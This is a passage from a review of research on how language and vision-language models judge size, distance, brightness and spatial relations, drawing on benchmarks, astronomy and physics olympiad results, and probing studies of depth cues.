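where P(T₁ | C₁) is the probability it gives to the first target after the first context. Each inequality compares a sentence with itself, so it doesn't matter whether "larger" is a commoner word than "smaller". The two contexts also contain the same words, which makes word association useless.

EWoK has 4,374 items in 11 domains. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and all did worse than people. The models did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations. This fits the results on size, but the models are small by 2026 standards. EWoK also measures the ability to draw conclusions from a context more than knowledge of how large particular things are.

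### How tall is this microwave?

Estimating size in units is a harder test. The most recent results come from *Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly of vision-language models. The researchers photographed 70 cluttered scenes and measured the objects in them with a tape. Their 331 questions ask for dimensions between 0.8 and 245 centimetres, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 10% of the measured value. They also gave the questions to ChatGPT 5.5 without the photographs.

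ChatGPT 5.5, given only an object's name and the dimension wanted, answered 36.9% of the 331 questions correctly. One person who saw the photographs answered 39.3% correctly, a difference of eight questions. The best of the 12 open vision-language models, which also saw the photographs, scored 30.8%. One person is a weak basis for comparison, and each score has a margin of error of about five points, but ChatGPT 5.5 did about as well as someone looking at the photographs.

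The score of 36.9% is better than it seems, because nobody can know which microwave a question is about without the photograph, and this limits the best possible score. The same study includes 10,482 questions about nine kinds of object, such as bicycles, books and chairs, but only 27 different wordings. A model that can't see the object has no reason to give more than one figure for each wording. ChatGPT 5.5 scored 32.4% on these questions, and many of its wrong answers must be due to how widely real books and bicycles vary in size.

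The 10% limit is also stricter than necessary for questions about apparent size. An estimate that is 20% too high counts as wrong, but would rarely change the answer about the mouse and the elephant. The score doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's answers outside that limit were close and how many were off by a factor of ten. No object was longer than 2.45 metres, so the score also doesn't measure whether ChatGPT knows the sizes of towers and mountains or the distances between places. *QuantiPhy* (2025) tests estimates of the sizes of moving objects, but from video, so it doesn't fill this gap.

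In 2021, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues predicted that scale alone would do little to help models and that text had little more to offer. Scale alone did do little for OPT, but the claim about text now looks weaker. Collier and colleagues list ChatGPT and text-davinci-002 at the same 175 billion parameters, so by their figures ChatGPT's higher scores came from better training, not size. They suggest that the causes were carefully chosen training text and further training on people's judgements of its answers. The people who made those judgements have lifted and measured things, but the model received the judgements without any pictures.

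ChatGPT 5.5's estimates are good evidence that a current model knows roughly how large household objects are, but they don't establish where that knowledge came from. Although the model received no photographs in this test, ChatGPT accepts pictures as well as text, so OpenAI presumably trained it on both.

### 110 centimetres or 1.2 metres?

A model that has the right figures still has to compare them, and GPT-3.5's errors on POSQA show that it can fail at this. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied the problem in seven open models with 4 to 32 billion adjustable values. A typical question is whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. If r is the number and s the size of its unit in metres, the correct answer depends on the sign of

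log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

which the researchers call the quantity margin. With logarithms to base 10, it is about −0.04 for this example, so the second length is larger, but only just.

The models were accurate when the two quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close. To find out why, Sasaki and colleagues tried to use simple formulas to predict the preferences of Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For pairs of lengths with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, where the longer is at most about 1.6 times the shorter, the true margin explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preferences. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76%. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, these cues give opposite answers, because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is longer than a centimetre.

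The researchers also altered the model's internal activity. Changing the parts that tracked the difference in numbers or units shifted the answer more effectively than changing the parts that corresponded to the full lengths. So the model seems to have compared the numbers and the units separately instead of converting both lengths to one scale.

This matters little for an elephant and a mouse, whose heights differ by a factor of 60, but it matters for a 110 cm child beside a 1.2 m fence, where the distances are equal and the small difference in height decides which looks taller. The models in this experiment had to name the larger quantity immediately. If they had first converted 1.2 m to 120 cm, they would only have had to pick the larger of two whole numbers.

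## Can language models calculate how bright or how large something looks?

Working out how much light a star gives out takes several steps, while deciding which of two lengths is greater takes only one. Astronomy teachers routinely set such multi-step problems, so their exams are the most direct test of level 4, getting the numbers right.

### A problem about two stars

Star A has magnitude 3.0 and is 20 parsecs from Earth. Star B has magnitude 5.5 and is 200 parsecs away. How do their luminosities compare?

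1. Recall: for magnitudes m, the ratio of apparent brightness is F_A/F_B = 10^(0.4(m_B − m_A)).
2. Arithmetic: the magnitudes differ by 2.5, and 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, so star A looks 10 times brighter.
3. Recall: each star's luminosity is L = 4πd²F.
4. Arithmetic: dividing one luminosity by the other cancels 4π and leaves L_B/L_A = (F_B/F_A) × (d_B/d_A)² = (1/10) × 10² = 10.

Star B looks ten times fainter but gives out ten times as much light. A solver who reads the magnitude scale backward gets 1,000 instead of 10, and one who forgets to square the distances gets 1. Both mistakes are failures of recall. Solving the problem hardly requires picturing the situation, because it gives both distances from Earth and mentions nothing in between.

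A small change to the problem forces the solver to picture where the stars are. If the problem leaves out star B's distance from Earth and says instead that B is 220 parsecs from star A and in exactly the opposite direction in the sky, the solver has to see that Earth lies on the line between the two stars, so B is 220 − 20 = 200 parsecs away. Putting both stars on the same side of Earth gives 240 parsecs and a ratio of 14.4. Using 220 parsecs as B's distance from Earth gives 12.1. The formulas and arithmetic are the same each time, and neither wrong answer looks suspicious. Dust also requires the solver to picture the situation. If a cloud in front of star B dims it by one magnitude, the true ratio is about 25, and the solver has to realise that the cloud affects B's light and not A's.

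### Gold medals and lost points

The International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics is a yearly contest for secondary school students. Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad*, gave five models the 49 theory problems and eight data analysis problems from its 2022 to 2025 exams. They left out the observation round because it requires viewing a real sky. Each model had one attempt at each problem and received the same sheet of constants as the students. The sheet lists the Sun's magnitudes and the length of a parsec but no formula for magnitudes, so a model would have to supply step 1 above from memory. Two former contestants who later led national teams graded every answer using the official marking scheme.

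On the theory papers, GPT-5 beat the best student in three of the four years, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in two. Every model would have won gold every year, except Claude Sonnet 4 in 2023, when it would have won silver. The median student scored between 20% and 39%, depending on the year. All five models' training data ended before the 2025 contest, so GPT-5 can't have relied on remembering the solutions for its 2025 score of 86.8%, which was slightly above its average.

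Pinheiro and colleagues then split the theory problems into 31 that mainly require physics and mathematics, and 18 that require the solver to visualise something, such as angles on the celestial sphere.

| Model | All theory | Physics and mathematics | Geometry and space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5 | 84.2% | 90.4% | 76.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 77.5% | 89.3% | 64.2% |
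| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64.7% | 77.1% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6% | 70.3% | 52.4% |

Every model scored lower on geometry, by 13 to 25 points. Conceptual and geometric errors together accounted for 60–70% of the points lost, and calculation errors for only a small share. One problem asked for a simple angle in an arrangement of detectors. The answer is 30 degrees, but every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 60. In another problem, about a solar eclipse, o3 and both Claude models assumed that the centres of the Sun, Moon and Earth lie on one straight line, which is generally false and made the rest of their solutions useless. Most of the geometry problems described the arrangement in words, so trouble reading diagrams can't fully explain the errors.

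Some of the gap may exist because the geometry problems were harder. The median student got less than a tenth of the points on six of the 18 geometry problems, compared with five of the other 31. But difficulty for students doesn't predict difficulty for GPT-5 well. It scored 91.5% on the problems rated hard and 84.6% on the easy ones. The scores also vary a lot from year to year. GPT-5 got 99.5% on geometry in 2022, when there were only four such problems, and 58.7% in 2024.

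The physics group includes problems on the brightness of binary stars and on photographing a star cluster. Pinheiro and colleagues don't report a separate score for brightness, so a model's 90% also covers gravity, cosmology and many other topics. The score is still strong evidence that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the two-star problem as first stated.

### What a calculator leaves undone

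Two years earlier, the best available model was far less reliable. Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, wrote 105 new science and mathematics problems and gave them to GPT-4 with either Wolfram Alpha, which computes answers and looks up data, or Code Interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. Both tools should make arithmetic easy, so the remaining errors are less likely to be arithmetic mistakes. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same set to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that writes out long reasoning before it answers.

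| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 "arbitrary numerical" | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 "calculation-free" | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| 20 "motivated numerical" | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

Random guessing would score about 22.6 on the middle set. Davis and Aaronson warn that the totals mean little in themselves, because they chose the problems to suit their own tastes.

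One of the numerical problems is to calculate an asteroid's apparent size, as an area of sky. The asteroid is 500 kilometres across, orbits the Sun at 2.4 times the Earth's average distance, and is in opposition, which means that the Earth is directly between it and the Sun. Its distance from Earth is therefore the difference between the two orbital distances, about 212 million kilometres, and the area is π(250/212,000,000)², or roughly 4.4 × 10⁻¹² steradians. A solver who put the asteroid on the far side of the Sun would add the distances and get less than a fifth of that area. GPT-4 solved the problem with Code Interpreter but set it up wrongly with Wolfram Alpha.

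GPT-4 could not find the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from the star Vega, which is 5.6 degrees, with either Wolfram Alpha or Code Interpreter. With Wolfram Alpha, it answered 0.005 degrees. With Code Interpreter, it answered that the angle depends on the time of year because the Earth and Vega both orbit the Sun. Vega does not orbit the Sun, and a calculator can't correct that kind of factual error.

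Davis and Aaronson found that GPT-4 did best when a single formula was enough. It often failed on problems that people would solve by visualising the scene or that required combining several kinds of calculation. It also had trouble phrasing requests that Wolfram Alpha could handle. In one question, Joe and Beth each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. With both tools, GPT-4 wrongly answered that this is impossible, as it would be if the lake were a point.

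The clearest failures were on eight multiple-choice questions about what an astronaut on the Moon sees during an eclipse. Guessing would get one right; GPT-4 got two with Wolfram Alpha and three with Code Interpreter. By 2024, o1-preview could solve the asteroid and Vega problems, and it answered all four eclipse questions correctly for an astronaut on the side of the Moon that faces Earth. It gave the same four answers for an astronaut on the far side, where they were all wrong because the Moon blocks the view of Earth. The problems and answers had been online for a year, but Davis doubts that this mattered much, and a model that had memorised the answers would presumably have got the far side right too. Most of o1-preview's other mistakes also involved spatial reasoning, such as failing to account for the Earth turning beneath a satellite.

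### Light and space in the examinations of 2026

The International Physics Olympiad covers optics and the rest of first-year university physics. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini got full marks on the 2025 theory exam. In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on the 2026 exam, and six of them, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 29.75 out of 30. One of the six, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also graded the answers. Favouritism is unlikely to explain much, because when it graded earlier exams, its totals were within one point of those given by human gold medallists.

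Across all the physics contests in that study, astrophysics and thermodynamics were the weakest subjects. Models usually made their main errors near the start, by choosing a wrong approximation or defining a variable wrongly, and seldom in the algebra. They then reasoned correctly from the error through the remaining parts, like someone who puts star B 240 parsecs away.

*PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for optics, with 824 problems from the training materials of Chinese olympiad students. Grok-4.2 got 25.4% of the final answers right, Claude Opus 4.6 21.3% and GPT-5.2 17.4%. Optics was the worst or second-worst of five fields for each of the six best models, whereas the 15 students who provided the human score did best in optics, at 57.3%. The students may have had an advantage, because such students practise on these materials. The models' low scores are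 also hard to reconcile with near-perfect results on olympiad papers, even though PhysElite's answer score gives no partial credit. The ranking of the fields is therefore more informative than the percentages.

An optics problem usually depends on where the rays go, so models may score low because they set up the geometry poorly. Xu and colleagues found some indirect support for this. When they gave six models a diagram of the solution process, the share of correct answers rose for all six, by up to 2.7 percentage points, while a hint in words changed it by at most half a point. But these results cover all fields of physics, and the diagrams may have given away more of the solution than the words did.

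The most recent astronomy scores come from *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026). On 204 text-only questions from the American astronomy olympiad, GPT-5.5 earned 71% of the credit and Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 68%. On 96 questions with images, GPT-5.5 earned 59%. These scores are lower than GPT-5's olympiad scores, but the conditions were harder because the prompt asked for a concise answer and GPT-5.5 ran without extra reasoning. Some of the answers that Lama and colleagues sampled started from the right relation but ended with a mistake in units or scale, or with the calculation unfinished.

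Newer models still make spatial errors, though the best make few. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tested 23 models that explore scenes through images, and 20 of them tended to underestimate distances. Even with all the necessary views, GPT-6.1 Sol's typical estimate was about 5% too short. In the two-star problem, the same error in one star's distance would make its calculated luminosity about 10% too low, because the formula squares the distance. GPT-6.1 Sol also got an object's direction wrong 3% of the time. Somewhat weaker models, such as GPT-6 Luna, mostly erred by locating an object correctly but describing it from the wrong viewpoint. o1-preview made a similar mistake about the far side of the Moon.

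### Hard examinations and easy stories

GPT-5 outscored every student on the astronomy olympiad's 2025 theory paper, yet it recommended walking to the car wash in three of ten attempts. These results are compatible if different things are hard for models and people. Most students lose points because they forget formulas, run out of time or make slips in long derivations, whereas a model has been trained on thousands of worked solutions and writes out algebra quickly. The difficult steps for a model may be ones that most people find easy, such as realizing that the car has to come along or picturing an astronaut with the whole Moon in the way.

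Examination questions also set up much of the problem for the model. Words such as "magnitude" and "parsec" point to particular formulas, and the question normally supplies the quantities that go into them. The car wash story includes a distance that the reader should ignore and leaves out the requirement that decides the answer. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) removed some of this help by placing seven models in simulated mechanics experiments, where they had to choose what to push and measure before they could calculate anything. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 67%. The researchers attribute the errors more to hasty answers and poor use of the measurements than to ignorance of physics. None of the experiments involved light, so they support the explanation only by analogy.

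*A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a similar drop within astronomy. Models that score about 85% on written astronomy questions, such as Claude Opus and Qwen3, failed badly on real observations, probably in part because they misread the images.

When an examination question does contain a misleading cue, strong models can answer it incorrectly. In one olympiad problem, a shell built around the Sun blocks all sunlight from reaching the Earth, and the task is to find the Earth's new temperature. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had the right formula but left out the shell, and answered absolute zero. The formula does give zero with no sunlight, but the shell absorbs the Sun's energy, heats up and warms the Earth with its own radiation.

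Such failures are easier to miss in an exam score than in a story. Olympiad graders deduct points only for the step where a mistake occurs, not for later steps that inherit it. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. On a ten-step problem with equal points for each step, it earns 95% of the points on average but solves the whole problem without a mistake only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. In the car wash story, noticing that the car must come along is nearly the whole problem, so a model that misses it gets no credit for correctly calculating how long the walk takes.

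## Can models that see pictures separate size from distance?

A photograph records only how much light arrived from each direction, so the viewer has to infer the distances that an exam question would state in words. In a photograph, a toy lorry one metre away would be as long as a real lorry 50 times its size and 50 metres away.

The same is true of whole scenes. A perfect doll's house at one-tenth scale, with bulbs that give off a hundredth of the light, would look nearly the same in a photograph as the real house, because every angle would be the same and the shorter distances would make up for the weaker bulbs. A viewer therefore can't work out from geometry alone how large the rooms are or how powerful the lamps are.

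People rely on cues instead. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, list nine from the psychology literature:

- Near objects overlap farther ones.
- On a level floor, distant objects stand higher in the picture.
- Of two objects of equal size, the farther one looks smaller.
- A mug or a lorry has a familiar size, which gives a rough distance in metres.
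- Tiles and bricks look finer with distance.
- Parallel lines converge.
- Haze washes out colours.
- A lens blurs whatever is out of focus.
- Shading and shadows show how objects stand relative to each other and to the light.

Most of these cues would look the same in the doll's house, so they show only the order and proportions of things, not their actual size or distance. Familiar size can give a distance in metres, but only to a viewer who already knows how large things are. A single light on a dark night offers almost none of the nine cues, so a photograph of it may fit a weak lamp nearby as well as a strong one far away.

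### From pixels to an answer

A vision-language model takes both pictures and text as input. Qwen3-VL, a family of such models from Alibaba, handles a picture roughly as follows.

1. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers.
2. A smaller network, the merger, combines the lists of neighbouring patches into one image token for every square of 32 by 32 pixels. A picture of 768 by 768 pixels becomes 576 tokens.
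3. The language part receives the image tokens along with the words of the question and processes them together in a stack of layers.
4. It then predicts the answer one fragment at a time, as it does for text.

No step in these models measures distance. The encoder may miss a distance cue, the merger may blur it, or the language part may receive it but base its answer on something else. Squares of the same size in the picture also cover more floor when the floor is farther away. In one computer-drawn scene, a square showing distant floor covered nine times as much area as one showing floor near the camera.

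### A broad test of physical scenes

*PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 vision-language models on 10,002 four-option questions about pictures and videos. Some questions are about size, depth and distance, such as which marked object is closest to the camera. Others are about light, such as whether a scene is getting brighter or dimmer. The rest cover topics like mass, temperature and collisions.

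People scored 95.9%. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 49.5% overall and 64.8% on the group of questions about relations between objects, which includes size and distance. On the group that includes light and viewpoint, it scored 30.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

The error analysis is less outdated. Experts sorted the mistakes that three models made on a sample of 500 questions. Depending on the model, 37% to 45% of the mistakes came from misperceiving the picture and 23% to 35% from missing knowledge. Faulty reasoning accounted for only 14% of GPT-4o's mistakes.

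Chow and colleagues then gave GPT-4o help with both problems. They added two programs that find and outline objects, a store of physical rules, and Depth Anything, which estimates how far away each part of a picture is. GPT-4o's score rose from 64.8% to 84.2% on relations and from 30.1% to 45.0% on the group with light. The overall gain of 18.4% is relative, equal to about nine percentage points.

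The researchers added all this help at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the depth estimates. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step had already raised the two scores to 70.5% and 36.0%. One of the stored rules was that a picture brightens as the light source gets closer. For questions about moving lights, the system could have given the model this rule, which a test of understanding should require the model to supply itself.

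### Which object is closer?

Current models do far better on simple questions about depth. In CV-Bench, an older benchmark, models must pick which of two marked objects is closer to the camera in each of 600 photographs. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) reports scores of 98.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 95.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 95.0% for GPT-5.5.

But in 85.3% of those photographs, the closer object also reaches lower in the picture. A program that always picked the object that reaches lower would therefore score 85.3% without estimating depth. On the 88 photographs where this cue gives the wrong answer, Dan's figures imply that Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 about 80% and Gemini about 77%. Those photographs may also be harder for other reasons, so the cue may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

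This shortcut often works in ordinary photographs because cameras usually point slightly down at things standing on the ground. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that the farther object was higher in 80.9% of the depth questions in another benchmark, EmbSpatial-Bench, and lower in only 10.7%. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, answered 73.3% of the questions correctly when the farther object was higher and 41.7% when it was lower. More training can strengthen a model's reliance on the shortcut. Training the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on two million extra examples of spatial questions raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9% when the farther object was higher, but reduced it from 32.6% to 24.0% when that object was lower.

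Apparent size is a less reliable guide to distance than height in the picture. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) examined pairs of objects in photographs. The lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in height, but the larger-looking object was closer in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in apparent size. The researchers also drew scenes by computer in which the farther object looked larger, or stood lower in the picture, than the nearer one. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly identified the closer object 97.2% of the time when both cues agreed with the true depth, 34.6% when apparent size was misleading and 45.0% when height was. Another open model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, scored 7.4% when height was misleading, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

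Photographers use the same ambiguity in forced perspective, where a large distant object looks like a small one nearby. Liu and colleagues based their test on this trick. Each scene has five objects of the same kind, one of them larger and farther away (or smaller and nearer), and the camera is placed where all five look the same size. The researchers then added cues one or two at a time, for example by raising the camera or letting a near object cast a shadow on a far one.

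With one cue present, 12 vision-language models averaged 51.7% on whether the odd object was closer or farther, hardly better than guessing. Depth Anything V2 scored 65.4%. On real photographs with several cues, the vision-language models averaged 60.5% and Depth Anything V2 averaged 93.8%, so the photographs contained plenty of information that the vision-language models didn't use. In early trials with a "not sure" option, the models almost always chose it. That answer is correct for pictures with no cue, but choosing it for nearly every picture doesn't show that the models can tell when the cues are sufficient.

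The 12 models, which included GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were mostly old or small. Dan's results suggest that the best models of 2026 mostly no longer rely on the height shortcut, at least in simple scenes. When Dan put objects on pedestals so that the shortcut gave the wrong answer to 16 questions, two of the three leading models got all 16 right and the third got 15 right.

### Depth that the answer ignores

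A model may detect depth and still answer wrongly. To check for this, Zou and Marttinen trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts one fact from a network's internal numbers. Theirs used the difference between the numbers for two objects to predict which was closer. They trained it on scenes where neither apparent size nor height indicated the answer.

In the drawn scenes where height misled, the probe picked the closer object 99.0% of the time using the numbers inside Qwen3-VL-8B, while the model's own answers were right 42.8% of the time. Information about depth had reached the language part, but the answers still followed height. To check that the probe wasn't relying on expectations, such as cups usually being closer than sofas, the researchers replaced photographs with a plain grey image. The probe's accuracy on photographs with misleading heights fell from 82.6% to 40.3%.

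Zou and Marttinen also amplified the signal. They shifted the model's internal numbers in one direction for the object that the probe classified as closer, and in the opposite direction for the other object. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4% when height was misleading and from 50.2% to 90.8% when apparent size was. So the model could use the signal once it was strong enough. On photographs with misleading heights, Qwen's accuracy rose less, from 75.0% to 80.6%, and Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, got worse.

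When image tokens enter a model's language part, they carry the distance order of two objects more reliably than the distances themselves. At that point in Qwen3-VL-8B, Zou and Marttinen's probe gave the right order 99.7% of the time. In Dan's scenes, a probe for each object's distance explained only 61% of the variation at that point, though 89% at a later layer. Questions about true size require the distances as well as the order.

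### True size and size in the picture

Dan's benchmark tests this step with coloured blocks, balls, cylinders and cones on a grey floor. In one scene, models must judge whether a pink cube is narrow enough to pass between two other objects. The cube is 132 pixels wide in the picture and the gap is 60, but on the floor the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so it fits easily. The gap looks narrow because it is farther from the camera and at an angle to it. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube doesn't fit, but all three answered that it does when given a map of the scene from above.

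Comparing widths in the picture gives the right answer for half of these questions and the wrong one for the rest. The models scored as follows on the medium-difficulty set, with reasoning set to low.

| Model | Widths in the picture give the right answer | Widths in the picture mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95% | 50% |

A viewer can correct for distance without knowing it in metres. Suppose a level camera stands at height h above a flat floor. An object of width W at distance d appears w = fW/d pixels wide, where f depends on the lens, and its base appears y = fh/d pixels below the horizon. Dividing one by the other removes both the lens and the distance:

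W = h × w / y

Dan wrote a program that calculates an object's real width from its width in the picture, the camera's height and how far the object's base lies below the horizon. For example, if the camera is 1.5 metres up, an object 50 pixels wide whose base lies 100 pixels below the horizon is 0.75 metres wide. On questions in which an object looked narrow enough to fit a gap only because it was farther away, the program was right 87% to 97% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 80% to 87% and Gemini scored 33% to 63%. GPT-5.5 scored 47% to 50%, no better than chance.

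Many of Claude Opus 5.5's remaining errors involved gaps that extended away from the camera. The program failed on those too, because scaling by distance doesn't correct for slant. With more reasoning, GPT-5.5's score on the misleading questions rose from 33% to 57%. Dan didn't collect human answers for these pictures, so nobody knows how many would fool people.

Dan asked the models to draw each scene from above to find out what layout they had inferred. All three usually ordered the objects correctly by depth but compressed the scene towards the camera. A map copied straight from the picture would keep 61% of the true depth relative to width. GPT-5.5's maps also kept 61%, Gemini's 63% and Claude Opus 5.5's 83%. The tendency to underestimate distances, which even GPT-6.1 Sol showed slightly, is consistent with this compression.

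An index borrowed from research on human vision expresses how much of the squashing a viewer undoes. If m is the share of depth that the viewer's map keeps and c the share that the copy keeps, the index is

ln(m/c) / ln(1/c)

which is 0 for a copy of the picture and 1 for the true layout. Claude Opus 5.5's typical value was 0.60 and GPT-5.5's about 0. People judging shapes on the ground with one eye score roughly 0.5, so even human size constancy is only a partial correction. That figure comes from real scenes, though, and the maps didn't predict which individual questions a model would get wrong.

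Earlier models had a weaker version of the same ability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 of them for size constancy. Their average score was 58%, and a model with ten times as many parameters typically scored about 13 points higher.

Judging sizes in centimetres is harder still, because the picture has to contain something of known size. In the tape-measure study by Meivar and colleagues, the best open model given the photographs did somewhat worse than the one person who answered.

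### Light, shade and shadow

Judging how light or dark a surface is involves a similar ambiguity. In the checker shadow illusion, a cylinder casts a shadow across a chequered board. Square A, outside the shadow, and square B, inside it, are the same grey in the picture, but A looks darker to most people. They misjudge the greys in the picture, but A is the darker square on the board it depicts, because B receives less light and must be paler to reflect as much.

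*Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023) compared four early vision-language models with people on illusions like the checker shadow, and the models' answers mostly didn't match people's. This mismatch is hard to interpret, because a model that calls the squares equal may have measured the picture correctly or failed to notice the shadow. *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024) tested models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, on look-alikes of famous illusions with the trick removed. These included look-alikes of size illusions and the checker shadow. The models tended to report illusions in these too. They seem to have mistaken the look-alikes for the famous pictures and given the well-known answers.

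Shadows also show the direction of the light. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, tested this with 458 photographed scenes. They asked models which way a visible shadow fell, then removed the shadow and asked which way it should fall. Finally, they showed the correct picture beside a copy with only the object and its shadow mirrored, and asked which was physically right.

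| Who answered | Visible shadow, left or right | Missing shadow, three directions | Correct or mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.1% | 46.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 50.8% | 63.0% |
| People | 97.6% | 85.7% | 90.9% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The human scores come from three students who each answered 80 questions per task. Both models could detect a shadow well enough, but had great difficulty using the sky, shading and other shadows to work out where it belonged. Newer models existed by the end of 2026.

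Asking 19 open models to reason step by step didn't help them, but letting them use an image generator did. Each model prompted the generator to add a shadow, without specifying where, and then read the shadow's direction from the resulting image. The average score for missing shadows rose from 35.6% to 58.9%. Morita and colleagues conclude that vision-language models lack knowledge that image generators acquire by having to produce plausible pictures. The generator clearly had useful knowledge, but the vision-language models may have had some of it too and not used it. Zou and Marttinen's probes found depth information in models that answered wrongly, and the shadow test didn't include a similar check.

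All of this concerns where the light comes from. A model could get every shadow right without knowing that a lamp looks dimmer from farther away. PhysBench's questions about brightening and moving lights come closer to testing that knowledge.

### Do pictures help with questions in words?

A picture helps when the text leaves out facts needed to answer a question. The three leading models scored about 50% on Dan's true-or-false statements without the pictures and 79% to 86% with them. A well-written lamp or cat question, however, already states or implies everything needed.

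The models scored 99% to 100% without a picture when Dan gave the objects' positions and sizes in words and defined terms such as "fits" exactly. Adding a picture to a written description could make the models' answers worse. In another version, the models received each object's measurements in pixels. When they also had the picture, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 15 points lower on the fitting questions where the picture misled than on those where it didn't. Without the picture, that gap disappeared for Claude, and it shrank from 68 points to 42 for GPT-5.5 and from 42 to 18 for Gemini.

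Replacing a picture with an exact description doesn't always solve the problem. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) asked models to predict chain reactions of balls, seesaws and dominoes in flat scenes. Giving the latest Claude models exact coordinates instead of the picture raised their scores by at most six points, because their main difficulty was finding the calculation that decided the outcome. The scenes have no depth, so misreading it can't have been the obstacle. The four-version lamp question also provides all the numbers, but the model has to realise that it should square the distance.

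Training on pictures may still help a model answer questions that contain none. The best evidence is the 2023 experiment in which a small model trained on captions with their pictures compared sizes better than one trained on the captions alone. Seeing objects together probably taught the first model something that captions seldom mention. But training on pictures doesn't guarantee that a model can reason about space in words. Qwen3-VL-8B, which was trained on many pictures, scored only 55.8% on Dan's statements when it received the coordinates as text.

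So pictures seem more likely to improve a model's knowledge of the sizes of objects than its use of a stated distance. The case that pictures help with brightness is weaker, because a camera that adjusts its exposure can make a dim lamp and a strong one look alike, and captions rarely include the distance to either lamp.

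## How does using a physical rule differ from recalling it?

A model can correctly answer a question about brightness or size by recalling a fact, such as "Sirius is the brightest star in the night sky", or a rule, such as "light dims with distance". It can also do so by applying a rule to a case it hasn't seen before.

Whether a question tests recall or the use of a physical rule depends partly on the model's training text. Suppose someone asks a model how bright Sirius would look from twice its present distance. The answer is a quarter as bright. If the training text included this exercise and its solution, the model only has to recall a fact. If it included the sentence "anything twice as far away looks a quarter as bright", the model has to recall that rule and apply it to Sirius. If it included only the formula F = L/(4πd²), the model has to work out that doubling d divides F by four.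 The answer would be the same in all three cases. Asking about 1.7 times the present distance might distinguish them, because few people have had reason to write down that Sirius would then look about 35% as bright (1/1.7²).

### Finding out what a model has memorised

To interpret a score, researchers need some idea of what the training text contained. Developers can search it for long runs of words that also appear in the test questions, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Most companies keep their training text private, so outsiders can instead use questions written after a model's training data ended, like those from the 2025 astronomy olympiad. That rules out copies of the questions but not older exercises of the same type. Researchers can also vary how much background knowledge they give the model, as in *PhysGym*, a set of simulated physics experiments, and measure how much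 the score changes.

Another method is to ask a model for the formula before showing it any data. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, collected 118 problems from current research, each with published formulas and the data they describe. They first gave 14 models only a description of the input and output variables and asked for the formula. Each model had five attempts, and the researchers counted the best published formula as recalled if at least three attempts matched its structure. All the models recalled the formula for 11 problems, none did for 46, and some did for the other 61. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44.1%.

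This check can err in both directions. A good physicist can sometimes work out a simple formula from the list of variables without having seen it before, and a model that can't produce a formula unprompted may still recognise it once it sees the data. But the check still shows which problems can't test discovery. In a comparison of ten models, recall was much higher for a collection of textbook equations than for these research formulas, and the inverse-square law is a standard textbook equation. Researchers can't find a model that hasn't seen the real law, so to test whether models can use it, they have to change either the facts or the law.

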